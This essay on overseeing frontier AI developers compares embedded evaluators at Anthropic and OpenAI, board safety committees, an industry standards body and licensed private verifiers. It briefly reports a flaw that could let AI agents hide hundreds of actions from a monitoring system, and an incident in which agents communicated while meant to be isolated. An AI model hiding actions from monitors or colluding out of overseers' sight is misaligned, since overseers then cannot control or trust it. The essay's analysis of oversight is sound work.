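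OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

The announced terms compare as follows.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
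|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people; Amodei promised permanent access | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed topic for each assessor |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | What the topic requires; no Slack |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo: approved staff; others only once OpenAI is involved |
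| Closed material | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Apollo: what OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Limits on findings | No company veto | Apollo: no veto over conclusions; Transluce: nothing public on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
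| Answering a redaction | METR can dispute it in public | Apollo can explain its effect in public |
| Power to delay or block | None | None |

Anthropic's terms are better for the public in nearly every respect. OpenAI's assessors get unusually detailed material on their topics, and Apollo may learn more about subversion in four months than a general team would. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

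### How access affects what evaluators write

METR had already worked inside OpenAI twice, both times with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. It accompanied them on site and issued them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

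OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Apollo's terms in November were better in this respect.

The other job was the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually provided and stood by their findings. They also disclosed that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from confidential material, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

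METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents also shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Even when a contract forbids a company to veto findings, evaluators still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's reasoning may still have been right, since a harsher report could have left the public worse informed if it had prevented later investigations.

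### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel safe talking to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Thezvi takes no position on whether the firings were justified.

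The three have since accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators, wrote that the November terms showed the promise to be "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

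Neither OpenAI's defence of its assessment programme nor these criticisms settle the dispute over the dismissals. A company has to be able to discipline someone who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning nonprofit, and the researchers may be right about the assessors' terms regardless of what they did themselves. The lesson their former colleagues draw matters most for embedded evaluation. If employees cannot tell which facts are safe to share with an evaluator, the cautious choice is to say nothing, and the evaluator won't know what it missed.

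### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's evaluators will attack Anthropic's newest models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a business relationship to protect as well as a fee.

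Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the same announcement. It said the money should come from a pooled fund or government, and that it was paying directly because neither arrangement existed. A pooled fund would help because no single developer could punish a critical report by withdrawing its fee. Licensed private verifiers face the same problem.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though its *Featured Research* page discloses that developers have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. It had little need for fees in 2026, since in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. That protects it from financial pressure by developers, but few evaluators could raise as much from donors, and METR still cannot do its assessments if a developer withdraws access.

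### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In both cases, outsiders work on site, read internal documents over a long period and get to know the staff, so they have a better chance of noticing when something changes.

One difference from bank supervision is the number of staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. Six people who must read a developer's internal reports while designing their own tests will leave a lot unread. Krell recommends that Anthropic add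 embedded staff as its models become more capable.

Independence is harder to fix. Rosenbacke and colleagues count an outside checker, even one working on site, as independent only if the organisation neither pays it nor has authority over it. METR meets the condition on pay, but Accenture does not. Industry funding does not by itself rule out independence, since banks fund some of their supervisors through compulsory fees. But a bank cannot choose its examiner or stop paying because it disliked the last report, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them.

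Bank examiners and METR differ most in what they can do when the company they are examining disagrees with them. A bank examiner works for a public agency. If the bank ignores a problem, the agency can move from a private warning to a formal order, and in serious cases it can restrict the bank's business. METR can raise a problem privately and then publish its criticism, but it can do nothing stronger. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the same of independent evaluators in general, who can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

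METR has one advantage over a bank examiner: it can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are generally confidential, and the public often learns of a problem only when the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and only later became binding in law. A voluntary start therefore does not prove that embedded evaluation will stay weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose using a contract to give an outsider the power to stop a system before any law does.

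### Whether publication changes decisions

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that an evaluator who publishes doesn't need a veto. A company that expects METR to expose a weak safety argument has a reason to strengthen it or delay the release. Publication also informs people who have power over the company, such as customers, courts and legislators. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited that incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so the testimony and the lawsuit can't be attributed to METR's report alone.

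It is hard to find a clear case in which an evaluator's publication changed a developer's decision about a model. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI patched the ones that affected its production safeguards. That is a real benefit of letting outsiders in, but OpenAI made the fixes after receiving the private report and before the public summary appeared. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

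Publicity may have had more effect on the companies' promises about oversight. Altman pledged employee-like access after the field was alarmed by details of the Hugging Face attack, many of which came from METR and Redwood's August report. But Amodei had made his own commitment first, and competition with Anthropic may explain Altman's pledge just as well. The Reuters story on editorial control may also have influenced Anthropic, which announced its generous terms with METR only days later. But a source told Reuters that Anthropic's position had begun to shift by 8 October, before the story appeared.

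A warning can also leave a safety question unresolved. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not properly verify the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity method of getting it to help with cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The institute had more technical expertise than most evaluators, but it could not make OpenAI delay the launch.

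Timing limits what publication can do even when a company takes criticism seriously. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Apollo's project will last four months. With new models weeks apart, findings will often come too late for the decision they concern, though they can still influence the next one. An evaluator that finished in time could publish a warning before a release, but as announced, neither Anthropic's terms with METR nor OpenAI's four agreements require the company to wait for the evaluator's findings before releasing a model.

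## Boards that can block a release

An embedded evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but only someone with authority over the company's managers can stop the release. A board of directors already has that authority and can use it without waiting for a new law. It can also read confidential material without any of it leaving the company. The company stays fully liable for what it releases, so a board's veto avoids the divided responsibility that David Sacks objects to in official approval.

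All of this depends on directors having less to gain from a release than managers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to arrange that in different ways.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until company leaders have dealt with its concerns. They brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. When OpenAI formed the committee in 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman was a member. That September, OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee without him (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

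The committee gained firmer legal support in October 2025, when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, and both set conditions for not doing so. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over what the corporation does on safety and security. On those matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.

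According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), both states' conditions also let the committee halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee can therefore act on a danger that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. As of September 2026, the framework still didn't mention this power, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitors the restructuring.

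The scope of the approval right is less clear. The memorandum refers to "model development and deployment", which could include training and internal use, but it explicitly mentions only the power to stop releases. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions.

The committee has formally requested a delay twice, Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

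This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. But Kolter's testimony could describe a three-day delay over a missing test result or a three-month delay over a dangerous ability, and the public doesn't know which models were involved.

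The committee is also less separate from the business than it looks. Kolter is the only nonprofit director who does not also sit on the corporation's board, so the committee's other members help direct the company whose releases they review. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to name at least one more director to serve only the nonprofit. With about a month left, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had named nobody. The company had added two directors, but they serve on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

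### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's check is less direct. The main power of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, is to choose directors. Anthropic says existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. The trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

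The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, which gave the Trust one of five board seats at first and three later. By 2026 the Trust had four of seven.

The trustees cannot directly order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If they thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. Those directors would then have to win a vote and instruct management, and the model might already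 be released by then.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal story, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. For *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) studied the company's certificate of incorporation and found a narrower right. Anthropic has to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors can intervene. There is no public report of the Trust stopping a release by either means.

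The Trust's majority on the board has also been fragile. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. In May another of the Trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, leaving three Trust directors and three others. Under the certificate then in force, Anthropic's chief executive normally broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over a release. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but loops found it still vacant on 7 October.

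Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The Trust still elects most of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. If he is right, the Trust protects the company's mission from outside investors better than it protects the public from the founders.

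Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to weigh money against safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

### Why a small power may be easier to use

OpenAI's earlier board had complete legal control of the company and used it to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

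Firing a chief executive, or replacing directors to change a decision, starts a fight over who runs the company, and employees and investors have strong reasons to take sides. A two-week delay to one model threatens them much less, and management can accept it without losing face. OpenAI's committee can delay a release and has apparently done so without trouble. Anthropic's trustees have to act by changing who sits on the board, which is a drastic step to take over one release. But if a committee has asked only for delays that management would accept, we don't yet know what would happen if management refused.

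### Boards with seats for outsiders

OpenAI's own board set up its committee, and Anthropic has a say in who becomes a trustee. A multi-stakeholder board would take members from several groups, such as government, research, workers and the public, and ideally let those groups choose them. Newman and colleagues, who want such groups to help set risk thresholds, do not treat industry-wide initiatives as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of the money. Their proposal leaves open who would get a seat, how members would vote and how long they could take. (Early drafts of California's SB 813 used "multistakeholder" for something else, private bodies that would certify developers.)

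Since 2020, Meta has had an Oversight Board of outsiders, including lawyers, academics and journalists, that rules on social media posts rather than AI releases. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The board's advice on wider policy is not binding, and Meta only has to respond publicly within 60 days.

In its best-known case, in May 2021, Meta's Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but found that the company's rules did not allow an indefinite penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and in June the company set the suspension at two years. But when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, a change that affected far more posts than any ruling, the board could only criticise Meta for acting hastily.

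Compliance is easy to check for a single post, because anyone can see whether it is back online. Compliance with policy advice is harder to check, so the Oversight Board's tracking separates recommendations that Meta has demonstrably carried out from those that Meta only says it has carried out.

A release resembles a single post in this respect, since outsiders can tell whether a company has obeyed an order not to release a model. Internal deployment is more like policy advice, because someone inside has to confirm that the company complied. If a board has binding power over releases but no say over the safety framework, the developer could change the standard the board is supposed to apply.

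### How the voting rule changes who can stop a release

Suppose a board has seven voting members. Two come from AI companies, two are government officials, two are academic researchers, and one represents workers and the public.

| Rule | Votes needed to stop a release | Smallest group that could do it | Allies the two company members need to prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | For example, both officials and both researchers | 2 |
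| Two-thirds needed to stop | 5 | For example, everyone except the company members | 1 |
| Two-thirds needed to release | 3 | For example, both researchers and the public member | 3 |
| Any member can delay for 14 days | 1 | Any member | They cannot prevent it |

Suppose both researchers, the public member and one official want to block a model's release, and the other three members want to allow it. Under a simple majority rule, the release is blocked by four votes to three. If blocking requires two-thirds, or five of the seven votes, the model is released. If releasing requires two-thirds, the model is blocked, and it would still be blocked if the official changed sides. A charter that promises "a two-thirds vote" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether that vote is needed to block a release or to allow one.

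An empty seat can leave a board evenly split, and the outcome then depends on the voting rule. If six members split three to three, the model is released under a rule that requires four votes to block it, but held back if release itself requires four votes. If the charter gives the chief executive the tie-breaking vote, as Anthropic's did, the company makes the decision.

The single-member delay gives a researcher who notices something the others missed in the test results two weeks to find three allies. It is also easy to abuse. If all seven members used it in turn, they could hold a model for 98 days, and with new models arriving weeks apart, that could amount to a permanent block. One of the company members might also work for a competitor. A sensible charter would allow one delay per release and exclude direct rivals from the vote.

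Deadlines require a similar choice about whether the board's silence counts as approval or refusal when time runs out. Approval by default rewards a developer for handing over its evidence late, while refusal by default lets members block a release without ever defending their decision. One remedy is to start the review period only when the developer has delivered a complete file, and to let the board extend it once if it publishes its reasons.

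Members would also have to read trade secrets, which is hardest for a public member, who is supposed to answer to people outside the board. A board could keep the technical file confidential and still publish how each member voted, how long a delay lasted and what kind of risk caused it. OpenAI's committee has not published even this much about its two delays.

### Whether a board would know enough and last long enough

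Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a model from the people who want to release it. Kolter can attend all of the corporation's board meetings and receive whatever safety information its directors get, but this only helps if management keeps the directors informed. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, but did not understand what it meant. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

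The committee could have its own staff. The California Attorney General secured the nonprofit's right to use the corporation's models, research and employees for free. In a dispute, the nonprofit's board decides what the nonprofit reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone assigned to support oversight. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the corporation as the part that ensures safety.

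Embedded evaluators could supply much of what the committee lacks. Requiring them to report to the committee before it votes on a release would combine their access with its power to block it. The White House Accord partly does this by asking a board committee to oversee the outside auditor's reports.

The same arrangement would help with expertise. Kolter can judge technical evidence himself, but few board members in this field can. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan's experience running a drug company is good preparation for asking whether a trial proves what its sponsor claims, but it doesn't help much with spotting a flaw in a test of whether a model is deceiving its developers.

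Staff can keep the power to shut a system down in an emergency, so a board's speed matters mainly for releases and restarts. Meta's Oversight Board is not an encouraging example, because its rules allow about 90 days for an ordinary case, although it can decide urgent ones within days.

The hardest problem is that the people a board restrains may be able to change the board. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and the state can sue over a breach of the agreement. But requiring notice is weaker than requiring permission, and the published conditions do not protect individual committee members from removal. The Oversight Board's charter gives members more protection, because its trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for how that member ruled. At Anthropic, loops assumes that a large enough majority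 of shareholders could dissolve the Trust, but this could not be checked because the trust agreement was not public.

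## An industry body or licensed private verifiers

A developer can change the powers of its own board more easily than those of a body it doesn't own. Two designs would let outsiders do the checking without waiting for a large government agency. In one, developers join an organisation that writes tests and applies them to every member's models. In the other, a government licenses private firms to judge developers' safety measures, and each developer hires one.

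### Hassabis's standards body

The best-known plan for a common organisation comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers.

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Public members outnumber industry members on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Firms that deal with the public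 generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

The body Hassabis proposes would also get most of its money from industry, because it would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models' files for anyone to use. Hassabis does not say how many seats the big developers would hold.

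The body would set minimum scores on a set of tests, and any model that reached them would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. It would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

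The compulsory stage would give outsiders the power to block releases. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally "before year-end". But he does not say in his essay who would decide that the tests worked well enough to become compulsory, or on what evidence. If the members decide, they can keep testing voluntary for as long as they like. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing. Dario Amodei would skip the voluntary stage and give a federal agency the power to block releases from the start (Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026)).

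In the voluntary stage, developers would hand over a model "up to 30 days" before release. A full thirty days would leave room for the twenty working days that some evaluators consider a minimum, but a developer that handed over its model two days before release would still comply. A test just before release would also miss harm done earlier, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

The proposal won support from people who rarely agree about regulation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks said it had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor. The SEC regulates securities, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory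 bodies. The White House Accord, which followed in September, did not create a self-regulatory body.

Also in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report relayed by Rubio-Licht. Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks, which began before that month's public argument over a slowdown. Musk suggested a simpler plan in which the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones would test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults but also a motive to exaggerate them.

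If the three companies set up a body by themselves, it would lack the compulsory membership that gives FINRA its strength, so a developer that failed a test could leave. Rivals that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law. Compulsory membership under a federal supervisor would deal with both problems, but it would probably take an act of Congress.

FINRA still has critics, even though membership is compulsory. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also has a federal supervisor, yet in one year-long period it never used its new power to label high-risk firms "restricted". A year is a short trial, but SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities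 cases and so has an interest in finding misconduct, counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label.

An AI body would depend even more on each member's fees. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one with little effect on its budget. If six developers split the cost of a standards body equally, expelling one would cut its budget by a sixth.

### From "regulatory markets" to a model law

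Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, developed the licensed-verifier design under the name "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it as a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators accountable for the results.

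Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a version called "private governance" and likened it to bank supervision. As *Liability for misuse of models* summarises it, developers choose whether to take part, and those that meet a licensed body's standards gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Hadfield, by contrast, would compel developers to accept a verifier. Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, later turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

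The case for both versions is that legislators and officials understand AI less well than developers do, and that any testing method they write into law will soon be out of date. A private verifier can change its methods without a vote in the legislature, and competition should push it to improve them. This partly addresses Holden Karnofsky's worry about premature rules, because the law sets only the goal.

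Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, also argue that a market for verification would build expertise outside the developers, who now hold most of the knowledge in the field, by drawing in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. They prefer this to an industry-run body because the verifiers would be outside the companies. Both advocate the idea, and Fathom sponsored California's bill to put it into practice.

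### Certification in the first draft of SB 813

California's Senate Bill 813 began in 2025 as a close match to the private governance model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the official summaries of the bill's successive versions, and the earliest summary describes how certification would have worked.

A private body would apply to the state's attorney general for a renewable three-year licence. Its application would have to include a plan for reducing the risks of the models it certified, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malicious persuasion, and models that act on their own or escape their developer's control. Once licensed, the body could certify AI models and applications that met its own requirements and decertify any that no longer did.

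In return for certification, developers would have gained an advantage in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. If the model had a valid certificate when the harm occurred, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the victim could have rebutted this presumption with enough evidence. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness, so the certificate would have made an already difficult case harder to win. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost this protection for later injuries. The summary contains no mention of a duty to withdraw a decertified model.

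This kind of legal protection conflicts with Sacks's argument that one party should carry all the responsibility. A developer might also seek the certificate mainly for its value in court and look for the easiest way to get one.

### What California enacted

The legislature removed most of this. By January 2026 it had replaced the attorney general with a state commission as the licensing authority and dropped the presumption of reasonable care. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June version gave the commission seven members from business, academia, civil society, labour and state government. They would have written minimum standards for obeying state law and advanced standards for going beyond it. Technology trade associations opposed the bill.

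The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no commission and no certificates. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", the law's name for approved verifiers. The verifiers will assess the risks of AI systems, but nobody has to hire one. They must report each year on their methods and funding, but need not report their findings about any model. If a developer ends up in court, an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

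Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A register can keep unqualified auditors out of the market, but CIO Dive doesn't mention any power over a developer's release.

Connecticut has stayed closer to the original idea. A law it passed in spring 2026 lets a state department approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully shield them.

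### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. These compliance audits check whether a company follows the rules that apply to it. That account mentions no way for an auditor to halt a release, but a bad summary could embarrass the company or draw prosecutors' attention.

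The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, is the most detailed version of the licensed-verifier design. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and OpenAI supports it. In September the bill was still before a House committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*).

The bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The verifier's work would cover internal use of models as well as releases.

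A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would have to prove that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The developer would then have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Most outside evaluators had much less access in 2026.

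At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not get a bad draft softened first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether it considers those fixes adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to respond to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy.

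The bill requires the developer to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations. It does not clearly require the developer to follow them, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The developer can keep releasing models during the 30 days. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the Secretary can then suspend the model.

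The standard verifiers would apply is looser than it sounds. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. But a verifier that expects a model to speed up medical research could accept a considerable chance of disaster, and two honest verifiers could disagree completely about the same model. A developer that chooses its verifier would have a strong reason to find out which one is more optimistic.

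| Law | Status | Who must use an outside checker | What the checker can do | Can a negative finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Nobody | Assess risks if a company hires it | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | The register creates no such duty | Register and meet standards for auditors | No such power reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Audit compliance; the developer publishes a summary | No such power reported |
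| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Large developers for audits; the very largest for licensed verifiers | Inspect records, recommend corrections, report to government, refer imminent risks | Only if the Secretary of Commerce acts on it |

None of the three enacted laws would do much while developers still decide alone. The FRONTIER Act would also start slowly. If it became law on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules, the first licence could follow at the end of June. Developers would then have up to a year to hire a verifier, so the deadline would fall in the middle of 2028.

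In return for these obligations, developers would get relief from some state rules. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 among the laws the bill is aimed at. It lists no protection from lawsuits for developers.

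### Why a developer shouldn't choose its own referee

The main objection to licensed verifiers, made in the AI Frontiers essay, is that they would have a financial reason to relax their standards. Under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay the organisation that checks them.

A verifier that depends on developers for its income has to win and keep their business, and developers want fast approval with few conditions. If one verifier demands three more months of testing and another accepts the existing results, a developer under competitive pressure has a good reason to choose the second. The strict verifier shrinks as it loses contracts to the lenient one. This can happen without bribery or lying, and a verifier may sincerely believe that its lighter tests are sufficient.

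Hadfield and Fathom rely on competition to improve the verifiers' methods. But competition pushes verifiers to satisfy the customer who pays them, which here is the developer. The public would suffer from a bad verdict but has no say in which verifier the developer hires next.

California's law and the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act both forbid a company from making payment depend on the result. But a developer could still pay in full for a critical report and hire someone else the following year. This is already a practical concern because Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluations.

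Supporters can reply that developers need a certificate that other people believe, and that one from a firm known for passing everyone would be worthless to insurers, large customers and courts. Freedman and Hadfield compare verification to the financial audit, which companies came to want as a sign of their credibility. Financial auditing is also the best-known case of the incentive going wrong.

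### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting and other work for Enron. Senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive, noted that Andersen's fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. When Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's technical standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters. That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits over several years by more than $500 million. It filed for bankruptcy in December.

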